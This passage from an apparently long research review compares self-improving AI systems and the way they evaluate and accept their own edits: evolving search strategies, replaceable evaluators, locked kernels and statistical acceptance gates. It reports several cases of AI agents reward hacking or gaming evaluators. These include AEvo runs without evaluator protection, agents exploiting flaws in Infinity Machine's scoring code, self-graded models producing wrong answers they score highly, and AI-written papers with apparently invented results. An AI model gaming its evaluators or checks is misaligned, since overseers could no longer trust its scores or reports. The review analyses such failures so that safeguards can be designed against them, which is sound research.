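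Forecasters are easy to compare because they can predict the same set of results. The same test would not work for selection rules, because different rules choose different parents, which produce different children, and a single run shows what happens under only one rule. *Predict Before You Modify* leaves the hand-written selection rule in place.

### EvoX: a second loop for the search strategy

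*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each selection rule a longer trial and its own score. It evolves programs that solve a particular problem, such as packing circles into a square. A language model writes all the new programs, so a parent is only a draft solution for the model to improve.

The inner loop looks for better solutions. At each step, the current search strategy chooses a parent from the database of past solutions, along with a set of other programs to show the model as inspiration. It also chooses a type of edit, which can be a small refinement, a large structural change or an unrestricted change. The model then writes a new program, the evaluator scores it and the program goes into the database.

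The outer loop searches for better search strategies by checking progress at regular intervals, which were every 10 steps of a 100-step run in the experiments. If the best score has risen by less than a set threshold over that interval, a language model writes a new strategy. The model receives earlier strategies, how well they did and a summary of the current solutions, such as the spread of their scores and how often the search has reused each parent. EvoX checks that the new code is valid and then switches to it, keeping all the solutions found so far. If the model repeatedly fails to write valid code, EvoX continues with the old strategy.

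Each strategy is a program with two functions. The "sample" function chooses the parent, the inspirations and the type of edit. The "add" function controls how new solutions enter the population, so the archive rules can be edited too. Liu and colleagues describe strategies for three of the tasks in detail. These strategies differ in how they sample and which edits they request, and the descriptions mention no change to storage.

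| Part of the loop | DGM | Hyperagents, main runs | Hyperagents, selection experiment | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the system plans a change | fixed | editable | editable | partly editable |
| Parent selection | fixed | fixed | editable | editable |
| Archive rules | fixed | fixed | fixed | editable |
| Evaluator and tasks | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |

In a run on signal processing, EvoX's outer loop changed the search strategy several times. The task was to write a program that filters a noisy signal, scored on a combination of accuracy, smoothness, low delay and few false changes of trend. EvoX began with random selection, which produced simple moving averages. At step 20 it switched to refining the best program, which hardly helped. At step 40 it switched to pairing programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a fast one, and the score rose by 0.119.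 A UCB rule with large structural changes then added 0.056, and small refinements near the end added 0.022. The final score was 34.1% higher than in a run that used random selection throughout.

### How EvoX scores a strategy

The outer loop gives each strategy the score

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W

where s_start and s_end are the best solution scores at the start and end of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for progress from a high starting point, where gains are usually harder. Suppose one strategy raises the best score from 0.50 to 0.60 in ten steps, and a later one raises it from 0.70 to 0.78. Their scores are 0.0128 and 0.0134, so the later strategy ranks slightly higher despite its smaller gain.

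This correction is often too weak, so J still depends heavily on how early a strategy ran. In a circle-packing run, random selection raised the score from 0.364 to about 0.95 in the first 21 steps. Much later, a strategy of requesting structural changes added only 0.003. The formula scores random selection about 60 times as high, yet Liu and colleagues credit the later strategy with the run's most important discovery, programs that adjust all the circles at once using a standard constrained optimizer.

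In addition to J, EvoX records the state of the population in which each strategy ran, so the model can look for strategies that worked in similar conditions. But EvoX does not continue a second copy of the run with the old strategy for comparison, so a strategy that takes over just before a lucky discovery gets the credit for it.

### What EvoX gained over fixed strategies

Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks, comparing it mainly with OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, which also use language models to evolve programs but follow hand-written search strategies. All four systems had 100 steps per task. On 172 problems from Frontier-CS, a benchmark of open-ended computer science problems scored from 0 to 100, EvoX had a median score of 75.5 and the next-best system had 56.2. On 14 tasks in mathematics and computer systems, the researchers ran every system three times with GPT-5 and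 three times with Gemini 3.0 Pro. EvoX had the best or joint-best average in 23 of these 28 comparisons.

One of the 23 is doubtful because, for signal processing with GPT-5, EvoX averages 0.711 in the paper's main results but 0.658 in an appendix, and GEPA's 0.689 lies between the two.

These systems differ in more than their search strategies, so a better test of strategy evolution compares EvoX with its own starting strategy, random selection, left unchanged for the whole run. EvoX had the better average in 26 of the 28 comparisons. The size of the gain varied widely, as the averages for five of the tasks show.

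| Task and model | Best of the three rivals | Random selection throughout | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing, Gemini | 0.617 | 0.553 | 0.735 |
| Circle packing, GPT-5 | 2.613 | 2.491 | 2.632 |
| Transaction scheduling, GPT-5 | 4,090 | 4,124 | 4,292 |
| Cloud transfer cost, GPT-5 (lower is better) | 690 | 659 | 662 |
| LLM-SQL, Gemini | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.728 |

Random selection beat EvoX on the last two tasks. With GPT-5, it also matched or beat all three hand-written strategies on four of the six systems tasks. Beating those three is therefore weak evidence for evolving the selection strategy, at least on systems tasks, because random selection, which never changes and ignores the scores, can beat them too.

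Liu and colleagues also varied the starting strategy on one task, the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks how to place points in a square so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. They tried four fixed strategies, including beam search, which keeps extending a few of the best candidates. Results from each fixed strategy levelled off early, and EvoX improved on them when it started from the same strategy but could change it.

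On the same problem, EvoX and GEPA both passed a score of 0.031 for less than $1 in model costs, compared with $7.60 for ShinkaEvolve and $15.40 for OpenEvolve. GEPA then stopped at 0.0323, while EvoX reached 0.0339.

Neither experiment removed J or switched between strategies at random, so it is unclear whether EvoX benefits from scoring its strategies or simply from changing them when the search gets stuck.

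### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from the baselines. Hyperagents compared its editable rule with a hand-written rule that people had already refined, and the editable rule did not beat it. The baselines for EvoX were mostly random selection and systems that random selection sometimes beat. The editable rule in Hyperagents also had a higher median than random selection, so the two results agree on that comparison. EvoX is compared with several sensible fixed strategies inside the same system only in the Heilbronn experiment, which covers a single task.

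Selection also covers more in EvoX than in Hyperagents. An EvoX strategy decides which parent the model edits, what kind of edit it should make and which examples it sees. In the signal-processing run, the largest gain came with a new way of choosing examples. Hyperagents could already rewrite how it planned and made edits in all three groups of runs, so the experiment measured only what control of parent selection added. One would therefore expect a smaller effect than in EvoX.

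*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In its system, AEvo, a separate meta-agent rewrites the search procedure between blocks of rounds. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, AEvo scored 53.8%. The best systems with fixed procedures, including the DGM, scored 44.3% and cost about a third as much per round. In one run on abstract reasoning puzzles, the early changes to the procedure mostly concerned how the system wrote and tested candidates, such as sampling several answers or repairing the code that read the feedback. The last two changes made the results worse.

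Credit assignment probably matters as well. A strategy in EvoX runs for at least ten steps and gets a score, whereas a rule in Hyperagents may last one round and gets none. However, Qu and Lu (2026) found large gains in *Bilevel Autoresearch* without scoring the rules. Their inner loop used a language model to tune the training of another, small language model. An outer loop wrote new search code for the inner loop and installed any that Python could import, without testing whether it helped. Over three repeats, the inner loop alone lowered the validation loss by an average of 0.009. Adding the outer loop, which used extra computing, raised the average reduction to 0.045.

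The three repeats with the outer loop gave 0.065, 0.011 and 0.058, so the benefit was unreliable, perhaps because nothing filtered out bad rules. Qu and Lu suggest that the inner loop kept proposing the same kinds of change, and that the new code helped by forcing it to try others. Each new piece of code also stayed in place for ten training runs, and giving a rule time to work may matter as much as scoring it.

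Rules for choosing parents would in any case be harder to score in Hyperagents, because its task scores are noisier. The score of a circle packing is exact, so any rise in the best score is real. A paper-review score is based on 100 papers and has a standard error of nearly 0.05, and the robotics score varies from one training run to the next. Testing rules would also take a lot of computation. A 100-round run on the two tasks uses about 84 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and if each rule were tested for ten rounds, one run could test only ten rules.

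The baselines and the wider scope of EvoX's strategies probably explain most of the difference, but no experiment has separated these causes. An obvious next step is to start Hyperagents with the hand-written rule, keep each new rule for several rounds, and return to the old one if progress slows.

### A fixed objective

None of the four systems changes its objective, so scores within each experiment remain comparable. EvoX's prompt specifies that scores are read-only, and Qu and Lu used the same validation loss throughout.

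AEvo keeps its evaluator where neither the meta-agent nor the agents it supervises can read or change it. Zhang, Gu and colleagues removed this protection, along with the organized record of past attempts that comes with it, and tested the resulting version on the task of speeding up a program. One of three runs found a fast and valid program, while the other two ended in reward hacking and produced no valid result.

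## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: replacing the evaluator during the search

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, unlike EvoX and Hyperagents, can replace its evaluator several times during one search. The system writes the candidate evaluators itself. A candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on an anchor, a fixed set of known judgments. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, according to which species must keep adapting just to maintain their fitness, because their competitors are adapting too.

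### Why a fixed evaluator may not be enough

Some tasks have no benchmark. For example, no program can test whether an agent has written a good research paper, but records of which papers conferences accepted can be used to measure how well an agent reviews papers. Similarly, people have graded large collections of proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and these grades can be used to measure how well an agent grades proofs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) uses such records to develop a reviewer or grader, which then scores the writer.

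Fixed evaluators can also stop being informative. When Iacob and colleagues ran a search with a single frozen reviewer, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, far above the acceptance rate for human papers. The reviewer can't rank writers that all score 100%, and some may have reached that score by exploiting its weaknesses.

Even where tests exist, a learned evaluator can use less compute than running them. Testing a coding agent takes many rounds of calls to a language model, whereas a simple code reviewer can judge the finished patch in one call. The reviewer can also assess qualities that tests miss, such as whether the code will be easy to maintain.

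### How an epoch works

Each entry in the RQGM's archive is a workspace, a codebase containing a meta agent and several task agents with different roles. For research papers, the roles are writer and reviewer. The meta agent can edit all the code, including its own, as in Hyperagents. Every task agent starts with a short generic prompt. The loop uses the HGM's estimate of clade metaproductivity, which pools the results of a workspace and its descendants, to choose which workspaces to modify or test.

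A search for better paper writers goes like this:

1. The loop freezes one reviewer as the evaluator. The period during which this reviewer stays in place is an epoch.
2. Meta agents create new workspaces, each with its own version of the writer and the reviewer. The frozen reviewer accepts or rejects papers from all the writers, while the loop tests the new reviewers on the anchor, which consists of human papers with known conference decisions.
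3. At a checkpoint, the loop compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor. If a challenger has a strictly higher score, it becomes the evaluator for the next epoch.
4. The loop then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates its statistics from what remains.

A workspace's overall score is the average of its scores in each role. If the frozen reviewer accepts 40% of a workspace's papers and the workspace's own reviewer judges 80% of the anchor papers correctly, the workspace scores 0.60. Iacob and colleagues call the erasure selective because replacing the evaluator invalidates the 40% but not the 80%, which is based on conference decisions that haven't changed.

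Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, up to 8,192 in a run of 12,288. Even if every checkpoint erased every earlier score, the run would lose at most 16,383 scores in total, counting any that it had to collect again. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the limit would be about 750,000. The loop also saves work by rescoring an old workspace only when the search returns to it, and it can reuse papers the writer has already produced.

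### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose the old reviewer accepted 16 of writer P's 20 papers. A stricter reviewer takes over and accepts 6 of P's next 20. Writer Q is created after the replacement, and the new reviewer accepts 8 of its 20 papers.

| | Writer P | Writer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the old reviewer | 16 of 20 | – |
| Accepted by the new reviewer | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Success rate if the loop keeps old scores | 0.55 | 0.40 |
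| Success rate if the loop erases them | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Q is better by the current standard, but P looks better when the old scores are included because an easier reviewer gave them. If P kept succeeding 30% of the time, it would need 80 papers under the new reviewer before its combined rate fell to Q's. Clade metaproductivity would also spread the error to P's ancestors.

Iacob and colleagues tested a version without erasure on paper review, using a smaller language model than in their main experiments. The ranking of workspaces barely changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. The version without erasure also brought back a reviewer it had already displaced, and later stopped replacing reviewers and kept revisiting the same workspaces.

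A ranking that includes old scores is likely to resemble the old ranking, so the correlations mainly confirm that erasing those scores lets a new evaluator influence the search. There is little evidence yet that erasure produces better agents. The reviewer from the run without erasure correctly judged 92.9% of anchor papers, compared with 95.0% for the full system, and both figures have margins of error of more than ten points.

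### Choosing the next evaluator

A challenger may have judged only a few anchor items, so the loop doesn't compare raw accuracy. It uses what Iacob and colleagues call the best-belief score. For an evaluator e that has been right S times and wrong F times on the anchor,

BB(e) = the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible value of the evaluator's true accuracy is, given its record and assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. The true accuracy has a 95% probability of being above the distribution's 5th percentile. A short record gives a wide distribution and therefore a low score.

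| Evaluator | Right on the anchor | Accuracy | Best-belief score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.69 |
| Challenger, after 10 items | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Challenger, after 20 items | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.73 |

The challenger is more accurate than the incumbent from the start, but it replaces the incumbent only after it has stayed more accurate for a longer period. Candidates also need at least five results before the loop considers them.

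Iacob and colleagues give a bound on how much quality a replacement can lose. Suppose every candidate's best-belief score is within η of its true accuracy on the anchor. If the loop chooses on the anchor alone, the new evaluator is at most 2η less accurate than the old one, because

new accuracy ≥ new score − η ≥ old score − η ≥ old accuracy − 2η

The bound is loose for small anchors because η is large. If the incumbent's true accuracy is 80%, its score of 0.69 is already off by 0.11, so the bound allows a loss of 22 percentage points. Reducing η to 0.02 at that accuracy would take about 1,100 anchor items per candidate. The loss is also measured only on the kind of item the anchor contains.

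The best-belief scores also have a guarantee, but it weakens with each replacement. Each score has at most a 5% chance of overstating the true accuracy, so over 11 replacements the chance that no score does so is only guaranteed to be at least 45%. Even this guarantee assumes that choosing the highest of many noisy scores doesn't make an overestimate more likely, which it usually does.

### What the system could not edit

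The scoring and orchestration harness, the anchors, and the data split into training, validation and test sets all stayed fixed. The meta agent received results only from the training set, while the loop selected workspaces on validation results. People also set the budget, the checkpoints, and the rules for choosing parents and replacing evaluators. Iacob and colleagues write that letting the system edit its scheduler and replacement rules would require much stronger safeguards.

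The RQGM therefore has limited control over its aims. It proposes evaluators, but a rule written by people determines which one it uses. As long as that rule depends only on the anchor, the underlying fitness criterion stays the same. A good reviewer is still one that agrees with conferences, and only the program that applies this standard to new papers changes.

### Papers written for a learned reviewer

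The main baseline is HGM-H, which combines Hyperagents with the HGM's search and keeps its evaluator fixed. In the paper-writing experiment, each writer worked from the titles and abstracts of human papers. A panel of four reviewers then judged 100 papers by each writer. One reviewer was a fixed prompt from Sakana AI, one came from the original Hyperagents experiments, one had evolved under HGM-H and one had evolved in the RQGM.

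| Reviewer | Accepts HGM-H's papers | Accepts the RQGM's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI prompt | 1% | 5% |
| Hyperagents | 12% | 40% |
| HGM-H | 64% | 86% |
| RQGM | 10% | 31% |
| Average of all four | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average without the RQGM's reviewer | 25.7% | 43.7% |

The lead is about 18 points with or without the RQGM's own reviewer, so the gain does not depend on that reviewer. It does not depend on a longer search either. Finding the best RQGM writer took about five times as many tokens as finding the HGM-H writer, but another RQGM writer scored 38.8% and took nearly the same number of tokens to find as HGM-H's.

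However, the writer in the baseline, HGM-H, learned from the Sakana AI reviewer prompt, which accepts only 13% of human papers and accepted just 1% of that writer's. With so few acceptances, the search had little basis for choosing between writers. Some of the RQGM's advantage probably comes from having a more useful reviewer rather than from replacing it during the search. A fairer baseline would have given HGM-H a good reviewer and kept it fixed.

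A bigger problem is that no person graded any of the papers. The writers and all four reviewers also used the same language model, GPT-5.5, so a weakness in how that model judges papers could affect the whole panel.

### Correcting leniency towards AI-written papers

Language models tend to overrate their own writing, which is called self-preference bias. Iacob and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognize and favour their own output. HGM-H's reviewer seems to have this bias. It accepted 45% of human papers, judging 88% of them correctly, but it accepted 64% of HGM-H's papers and 86% of the RQGM's.

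The anchor cannot correct this because it contains only human papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore added an "adversarial pool". When the loop replaces a reviewer, it collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and reviewers in the next epoch earn credit for rejecting them. The loop then chooses an evaluator by a weighted average of best-belief scores on accepted human papers, rejected human papers and the pool.

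The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of human papers and 31% of those by the best RQGM writer. Its instructions included the sentence "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." The search had produced both this reviewer's strict standard and a milder alternative early on, and the pool determined which of them won. The winner was harsher on AI-written papers but slightly less accurate on the anchor's task, judging 80% of human papers correctly, compared with 84% for the reviewer it displaced.

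Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally stringent towards human-written and AI-written papers. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good, and nobody has checked whether they are. If the AI-written papers are much worse, a reviewer that accepts 31% of them is still too lenient. Every paper in the pool also counts as deserving rejection, although no person has read them to see whether some were good.

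With the pool, the fitness criterion changes during the search. People, not the system, noticed the bias, so they designed this change and wrote it into the loop. The system then found a reviewer that satisfied the new objective.

### Proofs graded by the system's own grader

Olympiad proofs have a clearer standard than papers, and the graders see a reference solution. The RQGM's grader improved mainly through two edits. One turned a single instruction into a detailed rubric, and the other brought it closer to human practice by giving credit for terse proofs and arguments that differ from the reference.

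Each prover wrote proofs for 20 olympiad problems, and three graders marked each proof out of 7. Besides HGM-H, the comparison included IMO25, a human-designed pipeline that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The RQGM's own grader was again on the panel, and this time its inclusion affected the results.

| Prover | Mean, all graders | Mean without the RQGM's grader | Full marks without the RQGM's grader |
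|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45% |
| RQGM | 4.33 | 4.03 | 42.5% |

The RQGM's prover leads on the full panel but falls just behind IMO25 when its own grader is left out. It also falls behind HGM-H on full marks. Its own grader gave it an average of about 4.9, and the other two graders gave it an average of 4.03. None of these differences is reliable with only 20 problems, and the standard errors of about 0.4 are probably too small because they treat three grades of the same proof as independent.

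The gap between the graders may exist because the prover learned to tailor its proofs to this particular grader, or because this grader is right to credit terse proofs that the others mark down. People would have to grade the proofs to find out, which would not take long with 20 per prover.

In a separate set of proof experiments, Iacob and colleagues turned evaluator replacement off, the most direct test of whether it helps. The full system's prover scored 3.60, compared with 2.64 without replacement. Its grader agreed exactly with human graders on 67.3% of 548 proofs, compared with 56.0% without replacement. Both results favour replacement, but the 95% intervals overlap in each case.

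### Coding, where tests can check the reviewer

For coding, the loop can run tests on each patch, so the learned reviewer supplements the tests. The RQGM scored higher than HGM-H on two coding benchmarks, but neither result shows that it makes better coders. On Polyglot, the best RQGM coder passed 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%) and HGM-H's passed 116 (69.9%). DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark with longer tasks, had only 28 tasks in the test, of which the RQGM passed 23 (82.1%) and HGM-H passed 21 (75.0%).

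Token use was also mixed. On Polyglot, the RQGM matched or beat the baseline's score with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. One likely reason is that 90% of the accepted edits changed code or infrastructure that the coder and reviewer share, so one edit could help both. On DeepSWE, the RQGM needed about 37% more tokens than HGM-H to produce its best coder.

DeepSWE is more useful as a test of the reviewers. The loop replaced the code reviewer 11 times, and the anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48. Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer's verdicts during the search with the test results for the same patches. One reviewer had reached 0.36 on the anchor, well above most of its predecessors, but its verdicts did not distinguish passing patches from failing ones, since it accepted 92% of each.

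Only the last reviewer did better. It applied each patch to a scratch copy of the repository before judging it. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%. But it accepted only 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on passing and failing patches, was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for earlier reviewers and 0.50 for guessing.

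The search had already generated its best coder after replacing the evaluator three times, when the reviewers were still accepting almost everything, so their verdicts can't explain much of the coder's small lead. The reviewing code may still have helped, because one edit in the coder's ancestry changed how it used a review when revising its own patch.

### Weaker anchors and drift

Iacob and colleagues did not run the RQGM with a smaller or noisier anchor. They warn that a weak or biased anchor could let evaluators drift over successive epochs, and note that conference decisions and olympiad grades are imperfect. Other work has tested what happens when the anchor is very small or missing.

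In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Double Ratchet, a system that evolves an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. It must agree with an anchor of just ten items and with the consensus over unlabelled outputs. A second anchor, which the metric loop never reads, serves as an audit. On code generation, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet achieved 88–110% of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved with true answers or the best available rubric.

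When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric collapsed and detected nothing meaningful. Even with the safeguards, some skills gamed the rubric for reports. An independent judge detected the gaming, and adding one more detector fixed it. Ten items were enough to keep the metric from collapsing but not to prevent gaming. The RQGM has no such outside judge during the search, and it uses the same anchor at every checkpoint, so reviewers that happen to suit that anchor get repeated chances to be selected.

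The results are worse when a model trains on its own judgments with no anchor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* traces this kind of training to Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both writes responses and judges them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models this way on school mathematics problems while suppressing their step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. This is a concern for the RQGM, whose panel of paper reviewers all use one model.

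In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that graded itself improved at first. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it graded highly. Supplying the correct answer for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the collapse.

*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that self-training always needs an outside selection signal, because a model and its checker tend to eventually cooperate in reward hacking. That claim may be too strong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge trained to state its confidence kept its scores close to the truth over 25,600 answers per run, even as the model it was scoring changed. Its average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. But the model was small and its answers could be marked right or wrong, so this is weak evidence of how well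 a judge would evaluate research papers.

### From judging human papers to writing new ones

The RQGM's anchor measures how well a reviewer judges papers that people wrote. The search then uses that reviewer to judge AI-written papers, which can differ in important ways. The AI writer starts from a title and an abstract and has no tools for running experiments unless the meta agent adds some, so any experimental results in its papers are presumably invented. One late edit added "bounded-evidence writing rules", possibly to limit this.

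Most human authors in the anchor ran the experiments they report, so a reviewer can agree with conferences on 84% of those papers by checking only whether the reported evidence supports the claims, not whether it is real. A reviewer that judges the writer's papers the same way rewards convincing fabrications. Its anchor score would stay high, and so would the acceptance rates of other reviewers with the same habit. In that case, the rise from 21.8% to 40.5% could mean that the system got better at writing papers that look sound, without improving the research they describe.

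The adversarial pool helps with only part of this. It makes reviewers harsher towards the kinds of AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer accepted, but it gives them no examples of AI-written papers that deserve acceptance. A reviewer can do well on the pool by recognizing the style of machine writing, and a writer can then improve its score by changing its style.

Iacob and colleagues accept that an anchor limits evaluators to its own standard, and they expect additional objectives like the pool to allow progress beyond it. Those objectives need checking too. The obvious remedy is for people to judge a sample of the system's own output in each epoch and add those judgments to the anchor. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* suggests that the sample might not have to be large, since 1% of true answers prevented a collapse there. But those problems had known answers, whereas someone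 checking a paper with invented results would have to try to reproduce them.

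## Acceptance gates the system cannot edit, and how they fail

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace its evaluator during a search. Other designers put the evaluator and the acceptance gate where the system cannot edit them. The gate can still accept useless edits by chance, reward work that exploits a weak evaluator, or miss a loss that its tasks don't measure.

### A locked kernel and one edit at a time

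The research agent in *Infinity Machine* has a locked core program, called the kernel, that holds the evaluators, hidden test data, archive, spending limits and acceptance gate. An editable "genome" holds the prompts, tools, stored lessons and the meta agent's instructions. Anything the agent might have good reason to change belongs in the genome, unless changing it would let the agent alter its own grade. Eurisko, by contrast, had no protected code until after its heuristics had cheated.

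A change to the genome goes through these steps:

1. The meta agent reads records of recent runs and looks for weaknesses.
2. It proposes one edit of limited size. It also writes down the evidence for the edit, the cause of the problem and the improvements it expects.
3. After checking that the edit changes only permitted files, the kernel runs the edited agent on three held-in tasks, such as graph colouring, and two held-out tasks, such as packing items into bins.
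4. The gate applies its limits on lost score and added cost, and sends any gain above 0.3 to a person for review.
5. The kernel compares the results on each task with the written prediction, and uses a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing.

The kernel can compare an edit's results with the written prediction to distinguish the meta agent's understanding from luck. If the edit raises the score only on tasks that the meta agent did not expect to improve, the gain deserves less trust.

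So far the gate has tested only one change that the system wrote for itself. After 16 runs on research problems, the system turned its notes into four pieces of advice, such as avoiding search methods that earlier runs had tried. The kernel then tested the agent with and without this advice.

| Measure | Without the advice | With the advice | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in score | 0.927 | 0.944 | at least 0.897 (a fall of 0.03) |
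| Held-out score | 1.000 | 1.000 | at least 0.970 (a fall of 0.03) |
| Cost | $2.72 | $5.50 | at most $4.08 (1.5 times) |

The gate rejected the advice because using it cost 2.02 times as much. That seems reasonable, since each task ran only once and a gain of 0.017 is well within the noise. However, the held-out score was already at its maximum, so those tasks could reveal damage but not improvement. The gate also tested the advice on short programming tasks, although it came mostly from mathematical research, where extra experiments might have been worth the money.

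The meta agent had not yet proposed an edit, so all the system's research results came from the genome that people wrote. *Infinity Machine* acknowledges that it has no evidence of self-improvement on these problems.

### Gaming an evaluator that stays locked

The kernel also scores the agents' solutions to research problems. The agents found weaknesses in this scoring four times, usually within one round. One evaluator undercounted a model's size, and another gave a failed attempt more credit than a valid solution. Two versions of a program that judged astronomical claims rewarded agents for making many weak ones. All four are cases of metric gaming, because the agents did not alter the evaluators.

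Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the score of the solution they started from. In eight of those 39, some or all of the gain came from flaws in the evaluator that the developer later fixed, and locking the scoring code could not have prevented this.

Hidden test data and checks of the evaluator on known good and bad answers helped more. Agents still exploited some of the hidden scores until the developer fixed them. In two of the four cases, the agents described the weakness in their notes or final message, so reading these is an easy way to catch gaming. The developer did not search the logs systematically for attempts to read hidden data, so the absence of known attempts is weak evidence that there were none.

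### Why repeated tests need an error budget

Even with a perfect evaluator, a gate can accept a useless edit by luck. Testing at the usual 5% significance level limits this risk for a single edit, but a self-improving system may test hundreds. If n useless edits each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40% for ten edits and 92% for fifty.

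The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues controls the total risk with an error budget δ, which might be 5% for the system's whole life. Before each test, the system freezes the candidate and reserves part of the budget. One way to divide it gives test number k the significance level

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

The levels are then 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%. The chance of ever accepting an edit that is no improvement is at most that sum, even when each proposal depends on earlier results, because adding up the chances doesn't require the tests to be independent.

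| Useless edits tested | Chance of accepting at least one, testing each at 5% | Level of the latest test with a budget | Maximum chance with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.045% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.002% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005% | 4.95% |

A statistical test replaces the proof that the original Gödel machine required before it accepted an edit. Passing the test shows something weaker, that the new version probably scores higher on a stated measure. The test does not compare adopting the edit with continuing to search for a better one.

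SGM requires an improvement, whereas a rule that only forbids large losses can allow a series of small ones. Wu and colleagues trace this problem to earlier work on updating medical software. Ten edits that each lowered the score by 0.02 would all stay within the Infinity Machine's limit of 0.03, but together they would lower the score by 0.2.

The guarantee depends on a protected layer that contains the evaluator, the test data, the test code and the budget record. An edit to any of these needs a separate justification, because a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't cover it. Failed tests also use up budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

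### What the budget costs

Later tests need much stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of tasks that is always enough. For an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 0.06, the size of the search tool's measured gain, the formula gives about 5,000 tasks at the 5% significance level and about 9,100 at the stricter level of the tenth test. More efficient statistical tests need far fewer tasks, but 50 bugs would still be too few.

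Wu and colleagues compared gates in simulated runs of 40 proposals each, with 2,000 runs per condition. In one workload, the system adjusted a program that calculates integrals. A gate that accepted any proposal that looked better on eight sample tasks adopted a worse setting in 76.5% of runs, whereas SGM never did. SGM also reached a slightly higher final success rate, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations.

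Most of that benefit came from testing properly, and very little came from the budget. In the same workload, a gate that tested each change at 5% without a budget also made no mistakes. In four other simulated settings, such a gate accepted a non-improving change in 3.4–4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15–0.20% for SGM. The rate without a budget is low, presumably because a preliminary screen left only about four zero-effect changes per run to test and because the test itself was conservative. Nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were changes with no effect, which do little harm. When the useful changes were small, SGM accepted an average of 0.3 per run, while the gate without a budget accepted 1.3.

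The budget may be worth this drawback over hundreds of edits, or when a mistake is hard to undo. But Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any single test is capped, the system will eventually stop accepting edits. Their bound is far too loose to predict when this will happen.

They also tried SGM on two updates to an image classifier. The first raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 randomly drawn confirmation images, and the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images used to select it, but the gain disappeared in the confirmation test and the gate rejected the update. Two decisions are too few to show how SGM would behave over a long search.

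### Certificates that stay valid under repeated checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance. If the loop checks after every task and stops once the result looks significant, it will accept useless edits more often than the stated significance level. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-improving agent checks its own statistics every round, so its tests have to stay valid however often it checks.

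One such test works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The gate starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fraction λ of what it has on each task. After n tasks it has

M = (1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ)

Here X is 1 if only the new version solves the task, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they do equally well. If the new version is no better, the money does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level (α = 0.05), the gate can check after every task and accept the edit as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

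Suppose the search tool fixes five bugs that version 0 missed and fails on two that version 0 fixed, which accounts for the rise from 20 to 23. With λ = 0.5, the gate's total ends at 1.5⁵ × 0.5² = 1.9 units. Even if the five wins came first, the total would peak at 7.6 units, too few for the tool to be accepted. Eight wins without a loss would be enough. At the tenth test in an error budget, the target rises to 2,200 units, which would take 19 wins without a loss.

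Sengupta's own design, SEA, combines this kind of test with a fixed error budget. It records every decision and the budget spent in a ledger so that people can audit the run afterwards. Each statistical tool in SEA has a published proof, but Sengupta leaves the safety of the whole loop unproved, because an accepted edit changes the conditions under which the system tests later ones. He also left the gate for harness edits out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so those runs did not test how well that gate works.

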